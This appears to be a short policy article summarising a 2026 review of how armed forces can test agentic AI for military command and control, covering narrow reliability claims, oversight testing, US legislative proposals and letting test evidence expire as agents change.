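An army needs to know how software behaves before handing it a task. This is harder to establish for AI agents, which are models that use tools and memory to pursue a goal over many steps. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

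*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 testing practices to see whether armed forces can keep such promises. It explains that confidence in a system requires a claim about how it will behave, evidence from tests, and an argument for why the tests apply to the system in use. Agents mainly weaken the argument, because testers usually assume that a system will behave much as it did before, and an agent that remembers its work will be slightly different a week later. It may also consult sources that the testers never saw, and an early variation can grow because each step builds on the one before.

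Richard and colleagues conclude that existing methods can't support a broad claim that such a system is reliable, but can support narrower claims where the methods are mature enough. For the river crossing, "the agent gives commanders sound options" would be too broad. A narrower claim might be that, for a single brigade with bridging reports less than six hours old, the agent stays within the fuel limit in 99% of runs and ranks the same site first in 90% of repeated runs.

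They warn that an operator's presence doesn't prove oversight, but they don't assess how to test oversight. Such tests require experiments on people. Operators can also learn how far to rely on a system only if its performance is stable enough to measure. Some proposals for Washington would begin to address this. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require tests with a realistic civilian presence and assessments of how people and machines interact. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to test decision-support systems in realistic simulations, including under time pressure. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require AI systems that use force to make no more errors than trained human operators. That standard is much easier to apply to identifying a tank than to choosing a plan.

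Because an agent can change while it is in use, Richard and colleagues suggest setting a condition for when test evidence expires and making a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. A headquarters could, for example, let its permission to use a planning agent lapse after 90 days or whenever the agent gains a new tool. It should also stop relying on the reviewers' catch rate from the last planted-error exercise at that point, because the agent may since have started making different mistakes.
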